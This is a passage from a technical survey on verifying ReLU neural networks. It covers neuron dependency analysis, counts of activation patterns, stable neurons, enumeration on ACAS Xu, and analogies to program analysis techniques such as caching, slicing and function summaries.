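*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) provides a better measurement. Its verifier, Venus, writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron has a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The solver first allows δ to take any value between 0 and 1, then splits the problem until every δ is a whole number.

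Venus tests pairs of unstable neurons for implications. For two neurons in the same layer, it asks what values each can take when the other's pre-activation is exactly 0. In the smaller input region, where both inputs are at most 3/4, the test goes as follows:

- If z3 = 0, then z1 = 1 − x2, which is at least 1/4.
- If z1 = 0, then z3 = x2 − 1, which is at most −1/4.

z1 is always positive where neuron 3 switches, and z3 is always negative where neuron 1 switches. Therefore, whenever neuron 1 is off, neuron 3 is off too. Three similar tests, with the signs changed, cover the other possible implications between two neurons in a layer.

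For neurons in consecutive layers, Venus removes the earlier neuron's contribution from the later neuron's bounds. In the original square, z4 has an upper bound of 3.5, of which h1 contributes up to 2. Turning neuron 1 off lowers the bound to 1.5, so neuron 4 can still be on. If neuron 1 is already off, turning neuron 2 off lowers the bound from 1.5 to −0.5. At that stage of the search, neuron 2 being off implies that neuron 4 is off, though it did not at the start.

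Botoeva and colleagues run the analysis during the search because, they point out, one neuron's phase rarely determines another's while most neurons are still unstable. Once the search has fixed some phases, the bounds on the remaining neurons are tighter and more implications appear.

Botoeva and colleagues' test for consecutive layers finds only implications that start with the earlier neuron being off. A neuron that is off outputs exactly 0, while one that is on can output anything from just above 0 to its upper bound, so knowing that it is on does not tighten the later neuron's bounds. They state that no implications between consecutive layers start with the earlier neuron being on. This is true if we treat the earlier neurons' outputs as independent, but not if we account for their shared inputs, since neuron 3 being on forces neuron 4 on.

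Venus passes each implication to the solver as an extra inequality. For "neuron 1 off implies neuron 3 off", the inequality is δ3 ≤ δ1. If the implication depends on phases chosen earlier in the search, Venus adds terms that make the inequality trivially true when any of those phases differ, so it never removes a feasible pattern.

An implication between two neurons forbids one of the four combinations of their phases, which excludes a quarter of all conceivable patterns. Ten implications between ten separate pairs would leave (3/4)^10, or about 5.6%, of the patterns. The number of feasible patterns doesn't change, because the implications exclude only infeasible ones. The search time saved is smaller than these figures suggest, because a search with good bounds would have rejected many of the excluded patterns early.

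Botoeva and colleagues measured the effect on a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, Venus tried to prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.05 would not change the answer. They switched its techniques on and off, and averaged the time over images that every version could verify:

| Techniques in use | Images solved | Average time (seconds) |
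|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 98 | 38.15 |
| Implications within layers | 98 | 33.03 |
| Implications between layers | 99 | 30.06 |
| Both kinds of implication | 98 | 25.81 |
| All of Venus's techniques | 100 | 26.52 |

Using both kinds of implication cut the average time by about a third but solved no more images than the plain encoding. A tighter encoding of each ReLU, without the implications, solved all 100 but took 36.02 seconds on average. The implications therefore mainly sped up problems that were already solvable.

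The analysis also takes time, because it compares every pair of unstable neurons within a layer and between consecutive layers. It worked best when run at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 of the points where the solver allowed it. Botoeva and colleagues turned it off for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, and split the input region instead.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that a later version of Venus also uses implications to divide a problem into parts with fewer undecided neurons. This version scored 189 out of a possible 300 points on the three benchmarks it entered, but that score reflects the whole tool, not the use of implications alone.

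Dependencies are much stronger when the problem involves two nearly identical networks. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares a network with a version whose weights are intervals, and bounds the difference between each neuron and its counterpart. In one small example, the counterpart's output is always at least the original neuron's output and at most 0.2 more, so if the original neuron is on, its counterpart must be on too. Every neuron has a counterpart, so there are many such relations to use, whereas two neurons from a single network may have no useful relation.

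### Phases shared within a class

A neuron can also have the same phase on many inputs because the inputs are similar. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, looked for phases that inputs of the same class share. They recorded a neuron's phase as typical of a class if it occurred on at least a chosen percentage of that class's inputs, and otherwise left the phase unspecified.

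With the threshold set at 99%, 751 of the 1,024 neurons in a digit network (four layers of 256) had a typical phase for the digit 0, 745 for the digit 1 and 712 for the digit 4. But the full set of typical phases appeared in only 72%, 70% and 75% of the test images of those digits.

Those percentages are lower than 99% because each neuron can have different exceptions, but they are still far higher than independent exceptions would produce. If 751 neurons each had their typical phase on exactly 99% of images, with independent exceptions, only about 0.05% of images would match all of them. So many neurons must be more consistent than the threshold requires, or their exceptions must fall largely on the same images.

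Geng and colleagues use these shared phases to specify which inputs a proof should cover. They use a verifier to check whether every input with the shared phases gets the right label, sometimes only within a box around a given image. Fixing 751 phases leaves at most 273 neurons to split on, but the proof does not cover the 28% of zeros in the test set that lack some of these phases. If the input region implied the phases, fixing them would not reduce coverage.

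Many of the shared phases were unnecessary. Geng and colleagues released neurons one at a time and kept each one free if the verifier could still complete the proof. This left 480 fixed phases for the digit 0, and the share of matching test images rose from 72% to 99%. For the digit 1, 491 fixed phases remained and matched 99% of the test images, and for the digit 4, 506 remained and matched 97%. Fixing fewer phases covers more inputs but leaves the verifier more neurons to split on.

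*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups inputs whose activation patterns differ in few phases, so that a verifier can handle the boxes around them together. If two inputs differ in the phase of a neuron, that neuron must be unstable over any region containing both. If they agree, it may still be unstable, because other inputs in the region can have the opposite phase. The proof does not rely on the patterns being similar, so a poor grouping makes verification slower but cannot make a false property appear true.

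### Convolutional and sparse networks

In fully connected layers, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so a later neuron depends on nearly all earlier phases. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, connects each neuron to only a small patch of the image. The first layer of Ehlers's digit network has 507 nodes with 16 incoming connections each, or 8,112 in total. If every node were connected to all 784 pixels, the layer would have 397,488 connections.

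The patch of pixels that a neuron depends on grows with depth. If each neuron covers a 3-by-3 patch of the layer before, a second-layer neuron depends on a 5-by-5 patch of pixels and a third-layer neuron on a 7-by-7 patch. Two unstable neurons whose patches do not overlap can have any combination of phases if each pixel varies independently, because we can choose the pixels for one without affecting the other. Their phases may still be correlated on real images. Convolutional networks often end in fully connected layers, as Ehlers's does, and these layers combine information from distant patches.

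In a sparse network, most weights are 0, so there are few connections. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which studies networks for power systems, proposes making weight matrices sparse and retraining the network to make verification easier. Each weight set to 0 removes a term from a neuron's sum, and with it a possible bend in the neuron's switching surface. The remaining terms make up a larger share of the sum, so the phase of a single earlier neuron may be more likely to determine the neuron's phase, as in the comparison between 100 inputs and two.

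Some networks are sparse by design. Bak and colleagues describe a benchmark of networks that look up positions in a database. In the original system, one network selects which of several others handles a query. The benchmark merges them all into a single network whose weights are mostly 0, so a 336.5-megabyte file compresses to 790 kilobytes. Such a network is closer to an ordinary program, in which a branch selects one piece of code and leaves the rest unused.

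### Correlated branches in programs

Branches in programs also constrain one another, as the two tests in the Waterloo function do. The form of a condition can also depend on the path. Suppose we add the test `if r > 0` at the end of that function. If α > 8, then r = α − 7 and the test is always true. If α < 5, then r = α − 2 and both outcomes are possible. Otherwise r = 0 and the test is false. Like neuron 4, the new test has a different affine expression on each path.

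Programs and ReLU networks usually differ in how far the dependence reaches. The test on r depends on earlier branches only because they assigned a value to r. An analyser can trace those assignments and ignore branches that changed other variables. In the byte checks that Bailey and Nicholas describe, no two conditions share a variable, so no outcome affects any other.

In a fully connected network, tracing which variables appear in each condition does not reveal which conditions conflict. In the digit network, a third-layer condition generally involves all 784 pixels and the phases of all 20 neurons in the first two layers, so conflicting and compatible pairs of conditions may contain exactly the same variables. The analyser has to compare the weights and bounds to tell them apart.

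## How many activation patterns can occur

Ten of the running example's 16 conceivable patterns occur, so 2^N overstates the count there by less than a factor of two. For a single layer of 300 neurons with five inputs, it overstates the count by a factor of about 10^80. Having few inputs keeps the count low because every switching surface lies in the input space, and many surfaces cannot all cross independently in a space of few dimensions.

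### One hidden layer

In a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, each neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane, so the number of patterns is the number of pieces into which m hyperplanes cut the input space. We assume that the hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines in a plane means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1.

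We can count the regions by adding hyperplanes one at a time. In the running example, the first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second line crosses the first at one point, which divides the second line into two parts. Each part cuts a region in two, so there are now four regions. The third line crosses the other two at two points, which divide it into three parts. Each part again cuts a region in two, which brings the total to seven.

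The same step works in any dimension. Write R(m, n) for the number of regions that m hyperplanes make in n dimensions. A new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the m existing ones cut it into R(m, n − 1) parts. Each part splits one region, so

R(m + 1, n) = R(m, n) + R(m, n − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and a space of zero dimensions is a single point, so R(0, n) = R(m, 0) = 1. Pascal's triangle follows the same rule of addition, and the solution is a sum of its entries:

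R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For three lines in a plane, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

Hanin and Rolnick use this classical formula as their baseline and point out its two extremes. If m is at most n, the sum includes every subset of the neurons and equals 2^m. We can then choose an input that gives the m pre-activations any values we like, so every combination of phases is possible. If m is much larger than n, the last term dominates and the sum is roughly m^n/n!.

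For 300 neurons, the count depends on the number of inputs as follows:

| Inputs | Patterns of 300 neurons in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | about 2.0 × 10^10 |
| 10 | about 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 150 | about 1.1 × 10^90 |
| 300 or more | 2^300, about 2.0 × 10^90 |

With five inputs, adding a 301st neuron raises the number of patterns by only 1.7%, and doubling the layer multiplies the number by about 32. With 300 inputs or more, the extra neuron can double or nearly double the number. The formula therefore limits the count only when the layer has few inputs relative to neurons. When there are at least half as many inputs as neurons, more than half of all conceivable patterns occur.

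Hyperplanes that are not in general position make fewer regions. If no neuron has a bias, all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, and m lines in a plane make only 2m regions. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) study networks without biases in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*. They show that for one hidden layer, sufficiently small changes to the weights leave the set of patterns unchanged exactly when every r of the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, where r is the smaller of m and n. Almost all weights satisfy this condition. They also prove that for almost all weights in networks of any depth, sufficiently small changes leave the set of patterns unchanged, and they expect similar results for networks with biases. Small changes to the weights therefore don't normally alter the number of patterns, although how small they must be depends on the weights.

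Some patterns occur only on a set with no volume. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and six neurons. Two of the neurons have the pre-activations y and −y, so both can be off only where y is 0. The network has seven activation patterns, but two occur only on the line y = 0. A proof can skip these two, because the network is continuous and the linear programs for the neighbouring regions include their boundaries. In general position, every pattern that occurs does so on a region with volume.

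### Extra layers can multiply the count

A second-layer neuron's switching surface bends, but within each first-layer region it lies on a single hyperplane. A second layer of k neurons therefore cuts each first-layer region into at most R(k, n) pieces. Each later layer divides the existing pieces in the same way, so the product of the layers' maximums is an upper bound on the number of patterns. With five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, each layer contributes a factor of at most 2,369,936, and the bound is about 1.8 × 10^38. In a single layer, the same 300 neurons could produce at most about 2 × 10^10 patterns.

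For a network with d inputs and L layers of k neurons each, this bound grows like k^(dL). *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* quotes the same rate from earlier work. Adding a layer increases the exponent, while widening a single layer increases only the base.

Some networks do achieve exponential growth. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let one layer with two neurons compute

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

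This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0. It folds the interval in half and stretches the result to its original length. If a second copy of the layer takes t(x) as its input, its second neuron switches where t(x) = 1/2, which happens at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. In a third copy, the corresponding neuron switches at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. After L copies there are 2^L intervals with different patterns. Ten copies use 20 neurons and make 1,024 intervals, while 20 neurons in one layer with one input can make at most 21.

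Stargalla and colleagues credit the first bounds of this kind to Pascanu and colleagues (2014) and Montúfar and colleagues (2014), and list Serra and colleagues (2018) among those who improved them.

The simple product is often too high because an earlier layer can discard information. In the 22-pattern network from *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, the two first-layer neurons divide a plane of inputs into four regions. Four second-layer neurons can cut each region into at most 11 pieces, so the product allows 44 patterns. But the second layer receives two varying numbers only in the region where both first-layer neurons are on. In each of the two regions where one neuron is on, it receives one varying number, and four neurons can cut a line into at most five pieces. Where both are off, it receives a constant, so there is one pattern. The total is 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22, which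 is the maximum for a network of this shape. Six neurons in a single layer can also make 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 patterns, so adding a second layer doesn't raise the maximum at this size.

In the running example, depth even reduces the number of patterns by one. Four lines in general position would make 11 regions, but neuron 4's bent boundary crosses only two of the three straight lines, so there are only ten.

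### Random and trained networks

The folding network needs steep slopes. Each copy of the layer doubles the slope, so after L copies the output rises and falls with slope 2^L. Hanin and Rolnick prove that without such slopes, depth adds far fewer activation patterns than in the worst case.

Their argument is easiest to follow with one input. A new region can begin only where some neuron's pre-activation crosses 0, so the number of regions on an interval is at most 1 plus the number of crossings. A pre-activation with a moderate slope can cross 0 many times only by making small oscillations around it, and a random bias would probably shift the whole curve away from 0. Each neuron's pre-activation should therefore cross 0 only a few times per unit of input length, whichever layer the neuron is in. This suggests that the number of regions is proportional to N on a line and to N^n in n dimensions.

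The theorem covers feed-forward networks with random weights and biases, one output and no shared weights. It makes four assumptions:

- The weights have a continuous joint distribution.
- Any group of biases has a continuous distribution, given the weights and the remaining biases.
- At every input, a constant limits the typical size of each neuron's gradient, including the averages of all its powers. The gradient is the vector of slopes of the pre-activation with respect to the inputs.
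- Another constant limits how tightly the biases can cluster around any values.

For any large enough cube of inputs, the expected number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is then at most

(TN)^n / n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n.

Both T and the minimum size of the cube depend only on the two constants. Depth does not appear in the formula, though it can affect the constants. For wide, fully connected networks with standard random starting weights, the gradient constant stays bounded as long as the depth is small compared with the width.

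The result is an average over random networks, so any single network may have more regions. Hanin and Rolnick also note that nothing guarantees that the constants stay bounded during training. The theorem holds only for large enough cubes, so it does not cover the tiny boxes that many robustness proofs use.

The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several shapes to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. They started with one region and added neurons in order, splitting a region whenever the new neuron's pre-activation had different signs at two of the region's corners. Before training, the planes of a network with N neurons had, as the formula for one layer predicts, about N²/2 regions, which is about 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. During 20 passes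 through the training data, the number fell slightly and then recovered, and it never grew exponentially.

They then tried tasks where having more regions should help. They trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to classify digit images, some of which had random labels. Along lines through the input space, the network had roughly 96 regions, one per neuron, and only slightly more when more of the labels were random. They trained another network of the same size, but with two inputs, to memorise random labels for up to 5,000 random points in the plane. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions and gained some as it memorised more, but the total never exceeded a small multiple of the initial number. Training failed on the hardest version of the task.

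Gradient-based training on these tasks thus did not produce anything like the folding network. This does not guarantee that a verifier will never be given such a network, since someone could build one with many regions by hand.

### When there are more inputs than neurons

The digit experiments counted regions on lines and planes, but the images have 784 dimensions. A network with 96 neurons has fewer neurons than inputs, so the theorem's bound for the full input space is 2^96, the same as the trivial bound. The full space could still contain astronomically many regions, even with only about 4,600 on a plane.

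Gopinath and colleagues' digit network has 30 neurons and 784 inputs, so neither the formula for one layer nor the theorem gives a number below 2^30. The network on which Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus has 1,024 neurons, which is more than 784, but a single layer of that size in general position would still have almost all of its 2^1024 conceivable patterns, because 784 is well over half of 1,024.

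The polynomial part of the bound would apply to a larger network, but it would still have too many patterns for any computer to list. With 10,000 neurons in one layer and 784 inputs, the formula gives a number with about 1,190 digits. The number of conceivable patterns, 2^10000, has 3,011 digits, so only a tiny fraction of them can occur.

The number of dimensions in which the input can vary is what matters for a proof. If a property concerns only the brightness of one image, a single number specifies each allowed input, so the input region is a line segment. The experiments suggest that a network with 1,000 neurons would have roughly 1,000 patterns along an entire line, so a verifier could check them one by one. This advantage disappears if every pixel can vary independently.

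### Stable and unstable neurons

Most proofs cover a limited input region, and switching surfaces that miss the region don't affect the count. In the running example, shrinking the square reduces the number of patterns:

| Allowed values of x1 and x2 | Patterns | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| −1 to 1 | 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 1 | none |

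A neuron is stable if it has the same phase on every input in the region, and unstable otherwise. In the third row, x1 and x2 are always positive and their sum is at most 0.8, so neurons 1 and 2 are always on and neuron 3 is always off. Only neuron 4 is unstable, and it switches along the line x1 + x2 = 1/2. In the last row, all four neurons are always on, so the network is a single affine function on the region.

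With u unstable neurons, at most 2^u patterns can occur, however many neurons the network has. The count can also fall while every neuron remains unstable, as the second row shows. When neither input exceeds 1, neuron 3 can be on only if both inputs are positive, which eliminates two patterns.

Stability is easy to check for a first-layer neuron. Suppose each input can differ from a central value by up to ε, and let S be the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. If the pre-activation is z₀ at the centre, it ranges from z₀ − εS to z₀ + εS over the region. In the last row of the table, the centre is (0.8, 0.8) and ε is 0.2. Neuron 3 has z₀ = 0.6 and S = 2, so z3 ranges from 0.2 to 1 and the neuron is stable. It would become unstable once ε reached 0.3.

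S grows with the number of inputs, so small changes to an image can still make many neurons unstable. If a neuron reads 784 pixels through weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, S is 39.2. Changing every pixel by up to 0.05 can then move the pre-activation by up to 1.96 in either direction, so the neuron is unstable whenever z₀ is within 1.96 of 0. With changes of up to 0.005, it is unstable only when z₀ is within 0.196 of 0.

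A verifier may classify a stable neuron in a later layer as unstable. On the square from 0.6 to 1, h1 and h2 lie between 0.6 and 1, and h3 lies between 0.2 and 1. If the verifier treats these ranges as independent, it gets −0.3 ≤ z4 ≤ 1.3, so neuron 4 looks unstable. But the first three neurons are on throughout the square, and z4 is 1/2 wherever they are on. The number of neurons a verifier still has to split on therefore depends on how tight its bounds are, as well as on the network and the region.

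Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe earlier work that considered only input regions so small that every ReLU was fixed. The problem then becomes convex, but the proof covers only an approximation of the desired property. Their own verifier accepts larger regions and splits on a ReLU only when it has to. In their experiments, it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more. Encoding each ReLU as a choice between two cases and leaving the rest to a general-purpose solver worked only for very small networks, and Katz and colleagues report seeing that approach's 2^N worst case in practice.

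### Counts from exact enumeration

The ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks suit enumeration because each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. An exact enumerator sends the whole input region through the network as a set and, like a symbolic executor, splits that set only at ReLUs that can be either active or inactive within it. Its work therefore grows with the number of activation patterns that occur.

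Three measurements on these networks give a sense of scale:

| Input region | Paths through the network |
|---|---|
| Region of safety property 9, on one network | 338,600 |
| Region of safety property 2, on another | 484,555 |
| Entire input space (property 7) | hundreds of millions before the first violation |

Two separate enumerators produced the first figure. The third is only a lower bound, because the search stopped when it found an input that violated the property. All three are far below the layer-by-layer bound of 1.8 × 10^38 for this network shape, and below the 2 × 10^10 patterns of a single layer of 300 neurons in general position.

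Enumerating the half a million paths in the region of property 2 took about 11 minutes on one laptop thread and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. At those speeds, 2 × 10^10 paths would take about ten months on the laptop and a week on the server. For networks with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons, enumeration is feasible only if the input region is small enough to leave most neurons stable.

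Exact analysis of large input regions is slow even for ACAS Xu. The method in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) computes the exact set of outputs one linear region at a time. On property 1 it was slower than ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the output instead. The paper attributes this to the property's large input range, which produces many linear regions. However, the output sets can be reused for property 2, which has the same input region.

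Property 1 also shows that the number of patterns need not determine how hard a proof is. The property requires one output to stay below 1,500, and on at least one of the networks that output never reaches 1. A loose bound over the whole input region can therefore prove the property in one step, while an enumerator still visits every pattern.

### The difficulty of counting

Counting a network's activation patterns is hard in general, because its hyperplanes may be in special positions that the formula for general position does not cover. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the activation regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, where any one solution can be checked quickly, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest among them. No known algorithm solves any #P-complete problem in polynomial time.

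Their proof uses an older result about graphs. A small example has three inputs and three neurons with the pre-activations x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3. If x1 > x2 and x2 > x3, then x1 > x3, so the pattern on, on, off cannot occur. Neither can off, off, on. The six remaining patterns correspond to the six possible orders of the three inputs. Three neurons in general position would give all eight patterns, because there are as many inputs as neurons. With more inputs and a neuron for only some of the pairs, the count depends on which pairs have neurons, and no efficient way to compute it is known.

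A rough count may also be hard. Stargalla and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method that is guaranteed to come within a polynomial factor of the right answer, even for one hidden layer. An algorithm can find the exact count using little memory by testing each of the 2^N lists of phases with linear programming and keeping only a running total, but its running time grows exponentially. Other methods start in one region and move to its neighbours, so they only visit regions that exist.

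For two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues have stronger results about the pieces of the function that a network computes. There can be fewer pieces than activation regions, since neighbouring regions may share the same affine function. The researchers turn a logical formula into a network with two hidden layers whose output is positive somewhere if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and 0 everywhere otherwise. Deciding whether the function has more than one piece is therefore NP-complete, meaning as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. By contrast, deciding whether a network has more than one activation region is trivial, because it does whenever any first-layer weight is nonzero. With three or more hidden layers, even estimating the number of pieces to within a factor of 2^n is NP-hard. The estimation results do not extend to activation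 patterns.

A verifier doesn't need the count in advance, and checking every region can be feasible when the network has few inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that for networks with one hidden layer, the time to verify a property grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed. This is what we would expect from the formula for R(m, n), since with n fixed at 5 the number of regions grows roughly as m^5. But the exponent is the number of inputs, so the count grows much faster with m when the network has many inputs.

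### Path counts in programs

The same geometry applies to programs whose branches compare weighted sums of the inputs with constants. The Waterloo function tests one integer against two thresholds, 5 and 8. These cut the number line into three pieces, so the function has three feasible paths. A program with twenty tests of the form x > c, each with a different constant, would have 21 feasible paths out of 1,048,576 conceivable ones if every gap between the constants contained an allowed value of x.

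At the other extreme, b tests that each read a separate, independent input make all 2^b paths feasible, as in the byte checks of Bailey and Nicholas. A layer of m neurons in general position with at least m inputs also has all 2^m activation patterns. Each neuron may read the whole input, but the neurons can still take any combination of phases because their weight vectors are linearly independent.

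A parser that handles longer files usually takes more input bytes and makes more checks, and each new check can double the number of paths. Designers can, however, add neurons to a network without adding inputs. In a single layer with five inputs, each neuron after the fifth multiplies the maximum number of activation patterns by a smaller factor than the one before.

The share of infeasible paths in a program depends on which tests involve the same variables. A function that validates 30 unrelated fields, for example, can have a much smaller share than one that compares a single number with 30 thresholds. For a ReLU layer in general position, the numbers of neurons and inputs fix the share of infeasible patterns exactly over the full input space. With 300 neurons and five inputs, all but about one in 10^80 of the conceivable patterns are infeasible, meaning that no input produces them.

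## Techniques that need independent parts

A function that validates 30 unrelated fields can have more than a billion feasible paths, yet a programmer can check it one field at a time. Program analysers take similar shortcuts. They solve unrelated conditions separately, delete code that cannot affect the property, analyse a function once for all its callers, and abandon a path if it differs from an earlier one only in values that no later code reads. These shortcuts work best when large parts of the program do not interact. A fully connected network has few such parts, but weaker forms of some shortcuts still work on it.

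### Separate queries and cached answers

Suppose a path condition contains x > 0 and y > 5, and the analyser reaches `if x > 10`. To find out whether the true side is feasible, the solver needs only x > 0 and x > 10, because y can keep a value that already satisfied y > 5. KLEE sorts conditions into groups that share no variables with each other and sends the solver only the groups that share variables with the query. If the conditions are i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, a query about i needs i < j and j < 20, which share j, but not k > 0. Leaving out the other groups doesn't change the answer, because values that satisfy one group can't violate another.

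Smaller queries also repeat more often. In a function with thirty independent byte checks, an analyser that asks about both sides of every branch on every path makes about two billion queries. If it drops the irrelevant conditions, only 60 different queries remain, two for each byte. KLEE stores the answers and can use them even for queries that are not identical:

- If a set of conditions has no solution, adding conditions cannot create one. Since i < 10 and i = 10 conflict, they still conflict when the query also contains j = 12.
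- A solution to a set of conditions also satisfies any part of the set. The values i = 5 and j = 8 satisfy i < 10 and j = 8 together, so they also satisfy i < 10 alone.
- A solution to part of a query often satisfies the whole query, so KLEE tries old solutions first. The same two values still work if the query also contains i ≠ 3.

Cadar and colleagues measured the benefit on a large sample of Unix utilities. They ran each utility for five minutes with neither technique, then repeated the same work with one or both. The averages were:

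| Techniques in use | Solver queries | Total time (seconds) | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,717 | 300 | 281 |
| Separate groups | 13,717 | 166 | 148 |
| Cache | 8,174 | 177 | 156 |
| Both | 699 | 20 | 10 |

Splitting the conditions reduced the computation each query needed but not the number of queries. The cache alone removed about 40% of queries, and the two together removed 95%, because small queries match stored ones more often. The analyser still followed the same paths, but each path took much less computation.

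In the running example, the inequalities x1 > 0 and x2 > 0 start in separate groups. Neuron 3 then adds x1 + x2 ≤ 1 or its negation, which joins the two groups, and all later queries involve both inputs. In the digit network of Gopinath and colleagues, a first-layer neuron with nonzero weights on all 784 pixels puts every pixel into one group at the first branch, so later queries cannot be split.

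In a program, an equality test can split a group of conditions that share variables. If a path condition contains i < j and k < j, and the program then takes the branch where j = 8, KLEE can substitute 8 for j, and the other two conditions no longer share a variable. ReLU tests produce only inequalities, so they don't usually fix the value of an input.

A change of variables doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two first-layer neurons have pre-activations u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2. Their tests share no variable when written in terms of u and v. But x1 equals (u + v)/2, so the limit −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 becomes −4 ≤ u + v ≤ 4, which links u and v again. Even without input limits, the next layer would link them by adding the two neurons' outputs.

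Caching also loses most of its value, because a search that visits each partial pattern once never repeats a query exactly. Stored conflicts are harder to match because the inequality for a neuron's phase can depend on the phases in earlier layers. If neuron 4 is off, for example, x1 + x2 ≤ 1/2 under one first-layer pattern and x1 ≤ 1/2 under another. To reuse conflicts, a verifier has to record them as sets of phases.

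Old solutions are still useful because an input that reaches a neuron puts it in one of its two phases, so the solver only has to check the other. In the running example, checking both phases at every neuron takes 28 queries, two for each of the 14 feasible partial patterns that still need a decision. Keeping one input for each partial pattern reduces this to 14, which is a useful saving but much smaller than the twentyfold reduction in KLEE.

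### Slicing

Program slicing finds the parts of a program that may affect a chosen property, such as the outcome of a condition, as Lisper, Masud and Khanfar explain. A backward slice starts at the statement of interest and collects everything that its result may depend on:

```
a = 0
b = 0
if x > 0: a = 1
if y > 5: b = 1
assert a < 2
```

The assertion reads a, which depends on the first `if`. It doesn't depend on b, so the slice leaves out both lines that set b, and the number of paths falls from four to two. Slicing can therefore save more work than separate queries do, because it removes paths as well as reducing the work for each one that remains. Each independent branch it deletes halves the number of paths.

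Irrelevant code seems to be common in large programs. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* reports experiments on 69 Windows Vista device drivers with SMASH, a tool that combines proofs about all executions with tests of particular ones. Most of the complex code fragments were either easy to prove irrelevant to the property being checked or easy to get through with a directed test. SMASH is not a slicer, and the result doesn't show how many fragments fell into each group, but it suggests why ignoring irrelevant code can help.

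In the running example, a backward slice from z4 keeps h1, h2 and h3, and therefore the whole network. In the digit network, a slice from the score for one digit leaves out the sums for the other nine scores. Those sums have no ReLUs, so all 30 branches remain and the limit is still 2^30 patterns.

This kind of slicing drops a term only if its weight is exactly 0. A verifier can also replace small terms with ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 3h1 + 2h2 + 0.001h3, with h3 between 0 and 3. The verifier can replace the last term with an unknown number between 0 and 0.003, which removes h3 from the slice if no other neuron uses it. Any proof with a margin greater than 0.003 still holds. But the ranges add up, so replacing 500 terms of up to 0.01 each would leave an uncertainty of 5.

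A neuron that is off throughout the input region can also be deleted without changing the network's output there. Neuron 3, for example, is off whenever both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.4. A neuron that is on throughout the region has to stay because it may strongly affect the output, but the analysis doesn't need to branch on it.

A slice for a single input can be even smaller, but it may not be valid for other inputs. At (0.2, 0.2), neuron 3 outputs 0, so we can delete it without changing the result, but at (1, 1) deleting it raises z4 from 0.5 to 1.5. Such slices can help explain what a network did on particular data, but a proof over a region can use them only if the deleted neurons output 0 throughout the region.

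### Merging similar neurons

A verifier can also shrink a network by merging neurons that do nearly the same job. Take two inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and a network whose output is p + q:

```
p = ReLU(2a + 1.8b - 1)
q = ReLU(1.8a + 2b - 1)
```

Let r = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1), which uses the larger of the two coefficients for each input. Since a and b are never negative, r is at least as large as both p and q, and the output is at most 2r. The merged network has one branch instead of two, and its output can reach 6, compared with a true maximum of 5.6. The merged network is enough to prove that the original output never exceeds 6. A limit of 5.8 also holds, but the verifier has to restore the original neurons to prove it.

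Merging 100 neurons in pairs would reduce the number of conceivable patterns from 2^100 to 2^50. To get a safe upper bound, the verifier must take the larger coefficients when both neurons in a pair raise the output and the smaller ones when both lower it. If a neuron raises some later neurons and lowers others, the verifier must first make a copy for each role, which adds neurons before merging removes any.

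Merging neurons gives a looser bound when they take different inputs. Suppose p = ReLU(2a − 1) and q = ReLU(2b − 1). The true maximum of p + q is now 2, but the merged neuron is the same as before and still gives 6. Merging works best when neurons take the same inputs with similar weights, which is possible in a fully connected layer. How far a network can shrink depends on how many of its neurons are similar and how loose the bound can be while still proving the property.

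### Function summaries

A function summary lists what a function can do, so that an analyser need not explore its paths again at every call. Godefroid (2007), in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, gives an example like this one:

```
is_positive(x):
    if x > 0: return 1
    return 0

a = is_positive(y)
b = is_positive(z)
```

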